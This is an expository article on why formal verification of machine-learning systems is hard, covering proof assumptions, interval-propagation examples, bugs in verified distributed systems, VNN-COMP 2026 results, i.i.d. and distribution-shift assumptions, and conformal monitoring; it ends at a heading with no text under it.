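# Why Formal Verification of Machine Learning Systems Is Hard: Hidden Assumptions About Data, Environment and Algorithms

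## What a proof about a learned system establishes, and what it takes for granted

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a computer program meets an exactly stated requirement. Researchers have verified conventional software such as operating-system kernels and compilers, and they now attempt to verify machine learning systems, in which a computer derives the program from examples instead of a person writing it. Both kinds of proof start from assumptions, which are statements taken as true without proof. If an assumption is false, the system can fail even though the proof is mathematically correct. Proofs about learned systems require additional assumptions because the behaviour of these systems depends on their training data as well as their code.

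A learned program contains many adjustable numbers, and training sets them. In supervised learning, the developer supplies inputs together with the correct outputs (labels), and an algorithm changes the numbers step by step to bring the program's outputs closer to the labels. In reinforcement learning, the program tries actions and receives rewards or penalties instead of labels. Developers want the program to generalise, which means giving correct answers for inputs that were not in its training data, so they measure the result on a test set of examples kept out of training.

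Most work on verifying learned programs concerns neural networks. A neural network consists of simple units, called neurons, arranged in successive layers. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies a fixed function to the sum. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. For a given input, each ReLU is either on or off, and within any one pattern of on and off the whole network is a linear formula. But even a small network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2^300 patterns, roughly a 2 followed by ninety zeros, so nobody can prove anything about it by checking them one at a time.

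Verification begins with a specification, the mathematically exact statement of the property that the system is to satisfy. For a network f it nearly always has the same form:

for every x, if P(x) then Q(f(x)).

P defines a set of inputs, and Q is the condition that their outputs must meet. In the most common example, local robustness, P(x) means that x lies within a distance ε of one particular image, and Q means that the network assigns x the same class as that image. A verifier is a program that tries to prove such a statement, in effect by showing that there is no counterexample, meaning an x that satisfies P while f(x) violates Q. Testing can find a counterexample too, but passing any number of tests doesn't prove that none exists.

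Van Wesel and Goodloe (2017), in *Challenges in the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, a memorandum for the US space agency NASA, write that producing a correct specification is often the hardest part of using formal methods in industry, and they think a full specification of a learned program is almost impossible. This is because people use machine learning for tasks whose rules they cannot write down. No one has a formula for "this picture shows a pedestrian", for example. Verifiers therefore work on narrower statements. One of these, local robustness, requires a network to give the same answer for a picture and for slightly altered copies of it, whether or not that answer is correct. A network that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign in the original picture and every such copy satisfies this property.

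### A small proof, carried through

Take a network with one input x, two hidden neurons and one output y:

h₁ = ReLU(2x − 1), h₂ = ReLU(1 − x), y = h₂ − h₁.

Suppose x is the distance to an obstacle, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and a vehicle brakes whenever y is positive. The specification requires that y > 0 for every x in [0.4, 0.6]. Interval propagation, the simplest method of proof, tracks the lowest and highest possible values of each quantity through the network.

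- For x in [0.4, 0.6], 2x − 1 lies in [−0.2, 0.2]. ReLU turns the negative part into zero, so h₁ lies in [0, 0.2].
- 1 − x lies in [0.4, 0.6]. ReLU changes nothing here, so h₂ lies in [0.4, 0.6].
- The smallest conceivable y pairs the smallest h₂ with the largest h₁, 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. The largest is 0.6 − 0 = 0.6. So y lies in [0.2, 0.6].

The output is positive throughout, and a few lines of arithmetic have covered infinitely many inputs.

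Interval propagation is sound, meaning it never proves a false property, because its bounds may be too wide but never too narrow. It is not complete, meaning it fails to prove some true properties. For example, suppose the output is changed to z = h₁ + h₂ and the specification is z ≥ 0.45. The intervals now give only [0.4, 0.8], so the proof fails, although z never drops below 0.5. The lower bound of 0.4 comes from adding h₁ = 0, which requires x ≤ 0.5, to h₂ = 0.4, which requires x = 0.6. Interval propagation allows this impossible combination because it bounds each neuron separately, without accounting for the fact that both receive the same x.

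One remedy is to split the input range. The lower bound for z is 0.5 on [0.4, 0.5], 0.45 on [0.5, 0.55] and 0.5 on [0.55, 0.6], so three small proofs together establish what a single proof over the whole range could not. A second remedy is to keep bounds as formulas in x instead of numbers. For any slope a between 0 and 1, ReLU(t) is at least a·t. With a = ½ this gives h₁ ≥ x − ½, hence z ≥ (x − ½) + (1 − x) = ½. The x cancels, and the result is the exact minimum. How tight the bound is depends on the slope, and a network with many neurons has many slopes to choose. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe the leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, as combining the two ideas. It tunes its bounds by numerical optimisation and, where they remain too loose, splits the problem into cases. This can be slow, because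 every split can double the number of cases.

### What the proof left out

The braking proof is correct, but a vehicle that runs this network could still hit the obstacle. At x = 0.7, just outside the interval, y = 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1 and the brake stays off. If the true distance is 0.6 but the sensor reads 0.7, the vehicle does not brake. The theorem still holds because it is about the network's input, not the true distance. Someone who can tamper with the sensor can cause the same error deliberately.

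Other gaps concern what the specification describes. Someone chose the range [0.4, 0.6], and the proof gives no reason to think that these are the distances that matter. It shows that y is positive, which is of little use if the road is icy or if y = 0.2 means braking too lightly to stop the vehicle. It covers a single evaluation of the network, although braking changes the next distance and therefore the next output. It also treats the weights as exact real numbers, but the processor will round them. The proof doesn't use the training data, so the same three steps would work however these weights had been chosen.

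The proof also assumes that the weights do not change. Most supervised networks satisfy this assumption because developers freeze their weights after training. A frozen network always gives the same output for the same input, so one proof remains valid for as long as the network is in use. Van Wesel and Goodloe cite an early case in which Goodrich and Barron Associates verified a network that they proposed as a substitute for large lookup tables in aircraft fuel measurement. An online learner keeps adjusting its weights after deployment. Suppose that a single update moves the constant in h₁ from −1 to −0.7. At x = 0.6 the network then computes h₁ = 0.5 and y = −0.1. The old theorem still holds for the original network, but it does not cover the updated one.

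This problem has only partial solutions. A proof that the learning procedure converges remains valid after any update, because it holds for arbitrary data, but it does not constrain any particular output. Engineers can repeat the proof after each update, or only the part that the update affects, if the computation is quick enough. They can also check each action before the machine carries it out. Van Wesel and Goodloe give the example of a car's gearbox controller that learns by trial and error, where a simple check can block a downshift in first gear whatever the controller has learned. This works because the forbidden action is immediately recognisable. A classifier's output can't be checked for correctness in the same way, because the right label isn't available at that moment.

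### Why learning needs assumptions

Collecting more data does not remove the need for assumptions as long as some inputs remain unseen. Suppose an unknown function takes three yes-or-no inputs and gives a yes-or-no answer. There are eight possible combinations of inputs, and the training data give the correct answer for six of them. Each of the other two could have either answer, so four different functions fit the data perfectly. A learner that guesses "yes" for both gets two right under one of these functions, one right under two of them, and none right under the fourth, for an average of one out of two. Any other pair of guesses has the same average, whatever method the learner uses to choose them.

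This is a simple case of the "no free lunch" theorem. Van Wesel and Goodloe give the general form, which is that no learner can do better than random guessing on unseen inputs without some assumption from outside the training data.

The result depends on giving each of the four functions equal weight in the average. In real problems, some functions are more likely than others. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after one pixel changes, and learning works because the world has many such regularities. The theorem therefore doesn't show that learning is hopeless. But a developer who relies on a regularity is assuming it, and the six labelled cases cannot confirm that it extends to the other two. More data reduce the number of open cases but come nowhere near covering them all, since a picture of 28 by 28 dots, each black or white, can take 2 to the power of 784 forms.

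A verifier covers every input in the stated set, including unseen ones, but it checks them against Q, which a person supplied. If Q requires every input near a labelled image to share its label, then the specification itself contains an assumption about unseen cases, which the verifier cannot test.

Van Wesel and Goodloe sort the assumptions behind a learned system into four classes, which their gearbox example illustrates. Assumptions about the operating environment concern the physical surroundings, for example that the car never meets a slope of more than 20 per cent and only drives forwards. Assumptions about the platform concern the other components, for example that the sensors are accurate to within 5 per cent and do not fail. Assumptions about the data include that samples are independent and come from the same distribution, that similar inputs have similar outputs, that the modelled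 relation changes gradually, and that no adversary interferes. Assumptions about the algorithm are that the task is learnable from data, that the chosen model can represent it, that the reward leads to the desired behaviour, and that training does not get stuck in a poor solution. The classes are interdependent, since a sensor may be accurate only within a certain temperature range.

A proof also relies on the specification, which the memorandum discusses separately, and on the verifier, which is itself software. Both fit badly into this scheme, but experience with conventional programs suggests that they belong on the list.

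### Verified programs that failed

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three programs with machine-checked proofs. Each stores copies of the same data on several computers (replicas) and has to keep the copies consistent when machines crash and messages get lost. In more than eight months of reading code and testing, the researchers found 16 bugs. Eleven were in or around the shim layer, the small amount of code that connects the verified part to the operating system and the network. Three were in the verification tools and two in specifications. The table lists some of the bugs and the assumption that failed in each case.

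| System | Assumption | What can happen | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdi | One read from the network returns a whole request | The request arrives in pieces | The server crashes |
| Chapar | The network never duplicates a message | It does, and the server applies an old update again | A client sees an effect without its cause |
| Verdi | Entries in the log on disk are always complete | A crash interrupts the writing of an entry | The replica crashes again at every attempt to recover |
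| Verdi | If the saved state does not open, there is none | The operating system is briefly short of memory | The server answers as if earlier operations had never happened |
| Verdi | There is always enough stack memory | A replica falls more than 500,000 requests behind | The leading server crashes |
| IronFleet | The specification covers what clients expect | It leaves out the rule that each request takes effect exactly once | A faulty version passes verification |
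| IronFleet | The build tool notices when the prover crashes | It stops reading after the first message | Any program passes verification |

IronFleet's distribution paired a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, and this mismatch exposed the fault in the last row. The prover crashed at once, and the build tool treated the crash as a success, so it built even programs that asserted something plainly false. In Chapar, a test client contained a check that only repeated the condition under which it ran, so the check could not fail.

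None of the 16 bugs were in the verified protocols, although the researchers looked specifically for bugs there. By comparison, the public bug trackers of four unverified systems listed 12 protocol bugs in one year. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are far larger and in daily use, while the verified ones are research prototypes, and there are only three of them. Still, proof seems to have prevented bugs in the parts it covered. The bugs that remained were at the edges of those parts, in components that are typically a few hundred lines long. There was also disagreement about what counted as a bug. IronFleet's developers knew that their specification did not require each request to take effect exactly once, but they did not consider this a bug, because they understood the consistency property they had proved in a narrower sense than Fonseca's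 group did.

The attack on WPA2, the security protocol of Wi-Fi networks, exploited an event that the proofs had left out. When a device joins a network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a fresh encryption key. He, Sundararajan, Datta, Derek and Mitchell had formally analysed this handshake in 2005, as the blog post *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017) recounts. *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef and Piessens, 2017) showed that an attacker can replay the third message to make a device install a key that is already in use. The device then resets the counter that numbers its encrypted packets, and the encryption is secure only if no number is used twice with the same key.

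A paper for the Black Hat security conference, also titled *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, points out that the attack does not contradict any of the theorems. They established that the key stays private and that both parties are who they claim to be, and both remain true during the attack. But the proofs did not model when a device installs the key. *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* later presented the first model detailed enough to reveal the attack, along with a formal argument that the repairs work. The simplifications in earlier models are understandable, since the protocol's specification is more than three thousand pages long.

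The assumptions behind a proof are harder to inspect for a learned system. A programmer can read a few hundred lines of shim code and test its assumptions one at a time. Fonseca's group later did this with a toolkit that detects 13 of the 16 bugs. With a trained network, part of what the proof relies on is spread through the training data. Van Wesel and Goodloe note that sensor noise in those data can affect every later output, while noise in a single reading during use affects one output.

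### What verifiers can handle in 2026

The most systematic measure of the tools is VNN-COMP, an annual competition in which the organisers run every verifier on rented machines of equal cost. Each instance consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. The competition is growing. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reported eight teams and 16 sets of problems in the main track, and for 2026 Ladner and colleagues list 13 tools and 24 sets. Of the 3,373 instances in the 2026 main track, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 (94 per cent), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Developers at Stony Brook University built it within two months using Claude Code, a programming assistant from the AI company Anthropic.

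The 94 per cent is calculated over a very mixed collection of instances. Almost a third of them, 1,080, concern sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters (weights and constants). The networks of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft that has long served as a standard test, have 13,000. Image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters are now common, usually with local robustness as the property. The largest network in the collection, the image classifier VGG-16, has 138 million parameters, and its 18 specifications range from changes to a single pixel to small changes across the entire image. The collection includes problems whether or not a tool has solved them. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, are mostly represented by very small versions. One set contains two vision transformers, with two and three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters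 each, which classify only about 60 per cent of their test images correctly.

The properties being verified have become more varied than the systems' sizes might suggest. Some specifications require an estimate of a machine part's remaining life to change in the right direction when the sensor readings change. Others require a learned controller to keep a simulated quadrotor stable, or predicted settings for a power grid to stay close to the grid's physical limits.

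A proof covers only the parts of a system that the developers give to the verifier. In the sentence problems, a language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the small network classifies the list. The developers generate several rewordings of a sentence, find the smallest box that contains all the resulting lists, and use the verifier to prove that every point in the box gets the right class. The proof does not cover the language model, which determines whether a new rewording also falls inside the box.

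Time remains the main obstacle even for networks that developers train with provability in mind. Ladner and colleagues report a trial on six such image classifiers, in which the verifier α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 local-robustness properties. It left 2,994 undecided, about 5 per cent overall and 14 per cent for the worst network. Training for provability also lowers accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, one of the classifiers labelled 84 per cent of the images correctly, and the verifier could certify 66 per cent when each colour value could change by up to 2 steps out of 255. For a margin of 8 steps, the figures for a network of the same design were 57 per cent and 35 per cent.

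The tools also make errors. The organisers counted 94 wrong results from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, 58 from nnenum and one from α,β-CROWN. Agate, a newcomer, had 955, which its developer attributes to a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. The counts include missing or invalid counterexamples, so not all of these results are false proofs. SobolBox reports a property as proved when sampling finds no violation, and its author describes these verdicts as unsound.

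False proofs are also the hardest errors to catch. The organisers can check a counterexample by running it through the network, but if a tool reports a proof and no other tool finds a counterexample, they usually can't check the result independently. Two sets of problems address this. One consists of logic puzzles encoded as networks, with answers known beforehand, and the other contains planted counterexamples that ordinary searches tend to miss. In the longer term, the organisers want every verifier to output its proof along with its verdict.

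## Independent and identically distributed samples

The braking proof covered every input between 0.4 and 0.6, but for most tasks nobody can write a specification that covers everything a system will encounter. Developers therefore also estimate how often a system makes mistakes by counting its errors on a test set. To generalize from that count to future inputs, they assume that the samples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Van Wesel and Goodloe call this the most common assumption about training data and write that it is always false to some degree.

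A sample Z is an input together with its correct output. Samples Z₁, …, Zₙ are independent if, for any sets A₁, …, Aₙ of possible values,

P(Z₁ ∈ A₁ and … and Zₙ ∈ Aₙ) = P(Z₁ ∈ A₁) × … × P(Zₙ ∈ Aₙ).

Samples Z₁, …, Zₙ are independent if knowing some of them gives no information about the others. They are identically distributed if P(Zᵢ ∈ A) is the same for every i, for each set A. Two throws of a die meet both conditions. Two consecutive frames from a car's camera are not independent, because a pedestrian in one frame is usually still there in the next. Frames from July and from January may be independent, but they come from different distributions if it snows only in January.

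### From test errors to a guarantee

Suppose a developer tests a finished classifier on n samples. Let Xᵢ be 1 if the classifier gets sample i wrong and 0 otherwise. The developer knows p̂, the share of errors in the test, and wants to know p, the probability of an error on a new sample. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that p̂ is much too low:

P(p − p̂ ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2nt²).

Setting the right-hand side to 1 per cent gives t = √(ln 100 / (2n)), which is about 0.015 for n = 10,000. If the classifier got 1 per cent of 10,000 test cases wrong, the developer can claim with 99 per cent confidence that its true error rate is at most about 2.5 per cent. An exact calculation for right-or-wrong outcomes lowers this bound to about 1.3 per cent. It needs the same assumptions, but it is easier to see where Hoeffding's proof uses them.

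For any s > 0, a standard inequality due to Markov gives

P(p − p̂ ≥ t) ≤ exp(−snt) · E[exp(s(p − X₁)) × … × exp(s(p − Xₙ))],

where E means the average value. Independence is what allows the next step, which replaces the average of the product by the product of the averages. Each of these averages is at most exp(s²/8), because Xᵢ lies between 0 and 1 and has mean p. The bound becomes exp(−snt + ns²/8), and the best choice, s = 4t, turns it into exp(−2nt²).

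The assumption of identical distribution is in the words "has mean p", because the same p has to describe both every test case and the inputs the system will meet in use. If the test cases come from a different distribution, the algebra still works, but the result is a bound on the error rate for that distribution.

The classifier also has to be independent of the test samples, so the developer cannot use the training set for this calculation. Training adjusts the weights to fit those samples, and their errors then depend on one another through the weights. Bounds based on training data need an extra term to allow for this. Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, give the typical form: with probability at least 1 − δ, every model h in a class H satisfies

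true error(h) ≤ training error(h) + f(H, D, δ),

where D is the training set and f usually grows with the complexity of the class. They propose to feed such bounds into the hazard calculations that engineers already make for hardware. They also concede that the bounds for deep networks were still orders of magnitude away from the measured errors. When a bound is too high, their procedure is to add training data, above all edge cases, and start again. But edge cases that a developer picks by hand are more common in the data than on the road, and Kaindl and Kramer warn that this step may invalidate the assumption behind the bound.

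### Frames from the same drive

Suppose the 10,000 test cases are frames from 100 drives, with 100 frames from each. If one drive took place in fog, all its frames show fog, and a classifier that fails in fog may misclassify them all. A cautious developer treats each drive as a single case, whose value is the share of its frames misclassified. If the drives are independent, Hoeffding's inequality applies with n = 100. The margin grows from 1.5 to 15 percentage points, so with the same observed error rate of 1 per cent, the developer can now claim only that the true error rate is below about 16 per cent.

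This calculation allows for the worst case, in which all frames from a drive give the same result. If any two frames from the same drive have a correlation of ρ, and each drive contributes m frames, the variance of the average is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be under independence. With m = 100 and ρ = 0.1, that factor is 10.9, so the 10,000 frames are equivalent to about 920 independent ones. At the same correlation, recording more frames on the same 100 drives could not raise this number above 1,000.

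Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, handle the problem by resampling whole drives. They draw 2,000 random samples of drives from their data, with replacement, and measure how much the result varies between samples.

### When the inputs come from a different distribution

Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of the training or test data and that of the inputs in use. An error bound from daylight pictures still holds for daylight pictures, but it does not limit the errors at night, when the classifier could get every picture wrong. Distribution shift can occur without any change in the world. Van Wesel and Goodloe point to general-purpose systems that developers train on a wide variety of situations and then use in one very specific situation.

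WILDS, a collection of datasets published in 2021, helped to establish the practice of testing a model on hospitals, regions or periods missing from its training data to measure how much its performance drops. Poh and colleagues did this for end-to-end driving models, which turn sensor data directly into a planned path. They found that 89.6 per cent of the test scenes in NAVSIMv1, the standard benchmark for such models, lie within 4 metres of a training scene. A score on this benchmark therefore estimates performance on roads in the training data, but a car in use will also drive on other roads.

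To measure the difference, they divided the four cities in the benchmark into separate regions for training and testing. They trained each model once on the original split and once on the new one, then compared the two versions on the same 7,941 scenes, which were in neither version's training data. The original version's training data often included other scenes from the same places, but the new version's never did. Scores run from 0 to 100.

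| Model | Original split | Separate regions | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 87.45 | 81.39 | 6.1 |
| LTF | 81.02 | 77.19 | 3.8 |
| DrivoR | 93.16 | 89.72 | 3.4 |
| Ego-MLP, which has no sensors | 64.34 | 62.82 | 1.5 |

Safety fell more than the averages indicate. The share of scenes where DiffusionDrive failed completely, scoring zero, rose from 5.4 to 10.6 per cent. Most of the gap between the two versions of DiffusionDrive comes from places where a training drive of the original split had passed within 5 metres in the same direction. The versions differ by 6.9 points in those places and by 0.7 elsewhere. When trained on the original split, LTF and DiffusionDrive also drew roads outside the view of any camera almost as accurately as visible ones, which is hard to explain unless they had memorised the location.

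An earlier study by Löwens and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They removed Pittsburgh from the training data and found no drop in DrivoR's score on a benchmark with partly computer-generated views. Poh and colleagues also removed Pittsburgh, but they tested DiffusionDrive and LTF on recorded scenes. Both models lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh and less than one point in the other cities. Both results may be right, since the models and the scenes differ. Poh and colleagues leave open whether memorised locations also matter for generated views.

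In medicine, researchers commonly measure the loss in performance by testing a model at another hospital, and they report it as AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The review *Deep learning in the early diagnosis of acute aortic dissection* describes a model for detecting a tear in the aorta that fell from 0.86 to 0.67 at an outside hospital and recovered to 0.74 after further training on local data. *Cross-Dataset Generalization in Phonocardiogram Murmur Classification* compares heart-sound classifiers. Nine deep networks scored between about 0.82 and 0.90 on internal data, but their results on two outside datasets differed sharply from these scores. Two simpler models fell from 0.67 and 0.69 on internal data to 0.31 and 0.32 on one of the outside datasets, so they tended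 to rank healthy patients above sick ones.

But a distribution shift doesn't always reduce performance. The review *Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma*, on an eye cancer, found three studies with outside data. One model improved from 0.864 to 0.931, one went from 0.849 to 0.861 and one from 0.885 to 0.880. Three studies are few, and in one the predicted probabilities fitted the new patients badly even though the model still ranked them well. Still, a developer can't tell just from knowing that the distribution has changed how much performance will fall, or whether it will fall at all.

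### Certified test points

Developers who report formal proofs as a percentage still need the i.i.d. assumption to apply that percentage to future inputs. One of the CIFAR-10 classifiers in the verification competition had certificates for 66 per cent of the images, each a proof of local robustness around a single image. These proofs will almost never apply to an image that the classifier meets in use, because almost no such image lies within the certified distance of a test image. The claim that about 66 per cent of future images would also get a certificate is a statistical estimate, and it requires treating the test images as an i.i.d. sample of future ones. With 10,000 independent images, Hoeffding's inequality would then guarantee at least 64.5 per cent, with 99 per cent confidence.

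A developer could instead run the verifier on every input as it arrives. This needs no assumption about sampling, but the verifier may take minutes per image, and it would still prove only that the answer is stable.

Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) point out in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts* that most evaluations of robustness have used images from the training distribution. They trained robust models on several kinds of images and tested them on a kind they had left out. Certified robustness carried over to the new images to some extent, but how much had little to do with how similar the new images looked to the old ones, so developers cannot predict it from visual similarity.

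### Rare failures

Some systems must fail so rarely that testing cannot show they are reliable enough, even if the assumption is true. Suppose a system fails with probability λ in each hour, independently of the other hours. The probability of seeing no failure in n hours is (1 − λ)ⁿ, or about exp(−λn). If λ is larger than 3/n, this probability is below exp(−3), or about 5 per cent. After n hours without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n per hour. Showing at this confidence level that a system fails at most once in a billion hours takes about 3 billion hours without a failure, or 340,000 years. A fleet of 10,000 vehicles driving day and night would need 34 years, and its software would have to stay the same throughout.

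Butler and Finelli at NASA made a similar calculation for conventional software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They took a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight, or an average of one failure in 10 billion hours. Observing the first failure would take more than a million years on average with one copy under test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

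Engineers can reach such figures on paper by combining several programs and assuming that they fail independently. Butler and Finelli consider three versions of a program, written by separate teams, which run once per second and vote on the output. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, the chance of two failing together is about 3 in a trillion per run, or 1 in 100 million per hour. Without independence, the hourly figure could be anything from zero to about 1 in 100. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs each and found that versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

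Testing can refute the independence of such versions, but it can't confirm it at the reliability levels that matter. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in 10 million hours, joint failures are about a thousand times more frequent than under independence, but a century of testing will probably show none. Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability anyone can claim on scientific grounds is "relatively modest".

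### Can the assumption be tested?

Van Wesel and Goodloe list independence and identical distribution among the properties that are hard to verify statistically. Most practical tests check for a weaker property, exchangeability, which means that reordering the samples does not change their joint probability. Every i.i.d. sequence is exchangeable, so evidence against exchangeability is also evidence against i.i.d.

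These tests grew out of conformal prediction, a method that turns single predictions into sets or intervals that contain the true value at a guaranteed rate. Suppose a network estimates the distance to an obstacle, and the developer has 99 calibration cases, with known distances, that were not used in training. The developer gives each case a score, here the size of the network's error. If the next case is exchangeable with these 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90 per cent chance of being among the 90 smallest. If the 90th smallest calibration error is 2 metres, the developer reports every estimate as plus or minus 2 metres, and the interval contains the true distance with at least 90 per cent probability. The guarantee holds for any network, although a poor one produces wide intervals. The 90 per cent rate is an average over all cases,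 however, so it could be much lower at night if it is higher by day.

To test the assumption, the developer computes a p-value for each new case, which is the share of all the scores, including the case's own, that are at least as large as its own. An unusually large error gives a small p-value. If the data are exchangeable and the developer breaks ties at random, the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to bet against exchangeability. The bettor starts with a stake of 1. For each case, the bettor sets ε to −1, 0 or 1 before seeing the p-value p, then multiplies the stake by 1 + ε(p − 0.5). If the data are exchangeable, this factor averages 1 whatever the strategy. The probability that the stake ever reaches c is then at most 1/c, so an alarm set to go off at 100 has at most a 1 per cent chance of raising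 a false alarm, however long the system runs. If a shift pushes the p-values down to around 0.1, a bettor with ε = −1 multiplies the stake by about 1.4 each time and reaches 100 after about 14 cases.

The bets have to use the p-values rather than the full data. *Betting on Moments* (2026) explains that a fair betting scheme based on the full data can only leave the stake unchanged under exchangeability, so it has no power to detect anything. But converting the data to p-values loses information, which makes some shifts undetectable.

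*Conformal Blindness* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) demonstrates this with simulated pairs (x, y) in which y is on average half of x. After 10,000 pairs centred on (0, 0), the centre moved to (2, 2), and the stake grew to more than 10²⁵⁵. When the centre moved to (20, 10) instead, a much larger shift, the stake did not grow. The scores measured how likely y is for a given x, and that relation had not changed, since 10 is half of 20. The prediction intervals therefore remained valid and just as narrow, so this kind of shift does not harm the predictions. It can still matter for a proof. If a verifier had covered only values of x between −4 and 4, nearly every input after the shift would lie outside the proved range, although a simple range check would catch that.

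Other violations are undetectable in principle. If someone picks a hospital at random and then draws all the samples from its patients, the samples are exchangeable, so the test does not raise an alarm. But they depend on one another through the choice of hospital and give little information about patients elsewhere. Conversely, a test on raw camera frames can raise an alarm when nothing about the traffic has changed, because consecutive frames resemble each other and are not exchangeable. Scores based on errors require the correct outputs, which may arrive late or never. A test that uses only the inputs avoids this problem, but it cannot detect a change in the relation between inputs and outputs.

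Related methods for detecting when a change occurs often assume independence themselves. For example, *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) typically assumes the observations are independent before and after the change.

### Repairs and what they assume

If developers know how the inputs have shifted, they can reweight the test results. Suppose 90 per cent of the test cases are from daytime and 10 per cent from night, and the classifier misclassifies 1 per cent of the daytime cases and 6 per cent of the night cases. The test error rate is 1.5 per cent. If the system will operate half the time at night, each night case should count 5 times (50/10) and each daytime case 5/9 times (50/90), which gives the correct figure of 3.5 per cent. This method, called importance weighting, assumes that the error rate within each condition stays the same,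 that the developers know the proportions in use, and that every condition occurs in the test set. If the test set has no snow, for example, reweighting can't account for errors in snow. Reweighting also makes the estimate less precise. With these weights, 10,000 cases give about the same precision as 3,600 equally weighted ones.

The same idea works for conformal prediction. Prinster and colleagues weight the calibration scores to adapt to moderate shifts in the inputs, and they raise an alarm when the p-values stop being uniform despite the weighting. Their example is a program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Somewhat younger patients than before should cause no alarm, because the training data contain many young people. Much older patients should cause one, and so should a new microbe that is especially severe in children. For the microbe, a second test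 that uses only the inputs raises no alarm, which indicates that the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed. The method assumes that the estimated weights are correct. It also needs a technical condition that earlier versions of the paper left out, according to a footnote in the corrected version.

Other researchers try to prove guarantees that hold for all shifts up to a certain size. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, 2022) gives guaranteed lower limits on accuracy for every distribution within a given Wasserstein distance of the original. This distance is roughly how far, on average, the inputs would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The guarantee covers natural changes, such as shifts in colour or brightness, as well as deliberate ones. It relies on a new assumption, that the real shift stays within the given distance, and nobody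 can measure the shift for inputs that have not yet arrived.

In testable learning with distribution shift, a theoretical approach, the algorithm receives labelled training data and unlabelled inputs from the new setting. It either returns a classifier with a guarantee for the new setting or returns none, but it must return one if the inputs have not shifted. The algorithm can therefore check part of the assumption. The approach usually still requires that the training inputs follow a convenient distribution, such as the bell curve, and that some simple rule fits both the old and the new data well.

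A more practical response is to let the model adapt while it is in use. Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, change about 0.1 per cent of a driving model's parameters as new frames arrive. Each change is meant to make the model more confident about what is on the road and to bring its earlier prediction of the car's position closer to where the car actually went. The method discards any change that doesn't improve the position prediction. When the images were severely disturbed, it recovered on average 36 per cent of the lost accuracy in the planned path and reversed 30 per cent of the increase in collisions. It assumes that confidence and consistency are signs of correctness, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that a model can be confident and wrong. As with any online learner, proofs made before an update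 do not cover the updated model. Monitoring also becomes harder, because the betting tests assume exchangeable scores. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) examines how far that assumption can be relied on when the scores come from the adapting model itself.

### Why reinforcement learning breaks the assumption

In supervised learning, a developer can at least try to collect independent samples from a fixed distribution, but a reinforcement learner produces its own data by acting. Van Wesel and Goodloe use the example of a gearbox controller. When it shifts up, the engine speed drops, and this lower speed is part of the next sample, so successive samples depend on each other. The distribution also changes during training, because a controller that has learned to shift up early rarely encounters high engine speeds. During training, the controller sometimes chooses actions at random to discover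 better ones. If the developers turn this off before deployment, the distribution changes again.

Developers often store past experience and train on random selections from it. This weakens the correlation between neighbouring samples, but the stored data still depend on how the controller was behaving when they were collected.

An error bound is possible again once training has ended and the weights are frozen. The developer can then treat each complete run as one sample, as with the drives above, and choose the starting conditions for each run independently. Hoeffding's inequality then applies to the share of runs that end in failure. The bound holds in deployment only if the starting conditions and the behaviour of the surroundings match those in the test runs. Driving for 10,000 seconds in runs of 100 seconds gives only 100 samples.

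## Proximity and smoothness: whether similar inputs should have similar outputs

An i.i.d. test set can show how often a classifier is wrong, but not whether it is right about a particular new input. To say anything about that input, a developer has to assume that it resembles known inputs in the ways that matter. Van Wesel and Goodloe divide this idea into two assumptions. Proximity means that inputs close to each other have outputs close to each other. Their definition uses a test T, which is true when two things are close by some chosen measure:

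if T(a, b) then T(f(a), f(b)),

where f is the learned program. Smoothness means that the modelled relation changes gradually between known points, and without it there is little sense in interpolating. Formally, they require a smooth function to have derivatives of all orders everywhere in its domain. They consider both assumptions often true but not always, and their gearbox example relies on both.

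### Testing the two definitions

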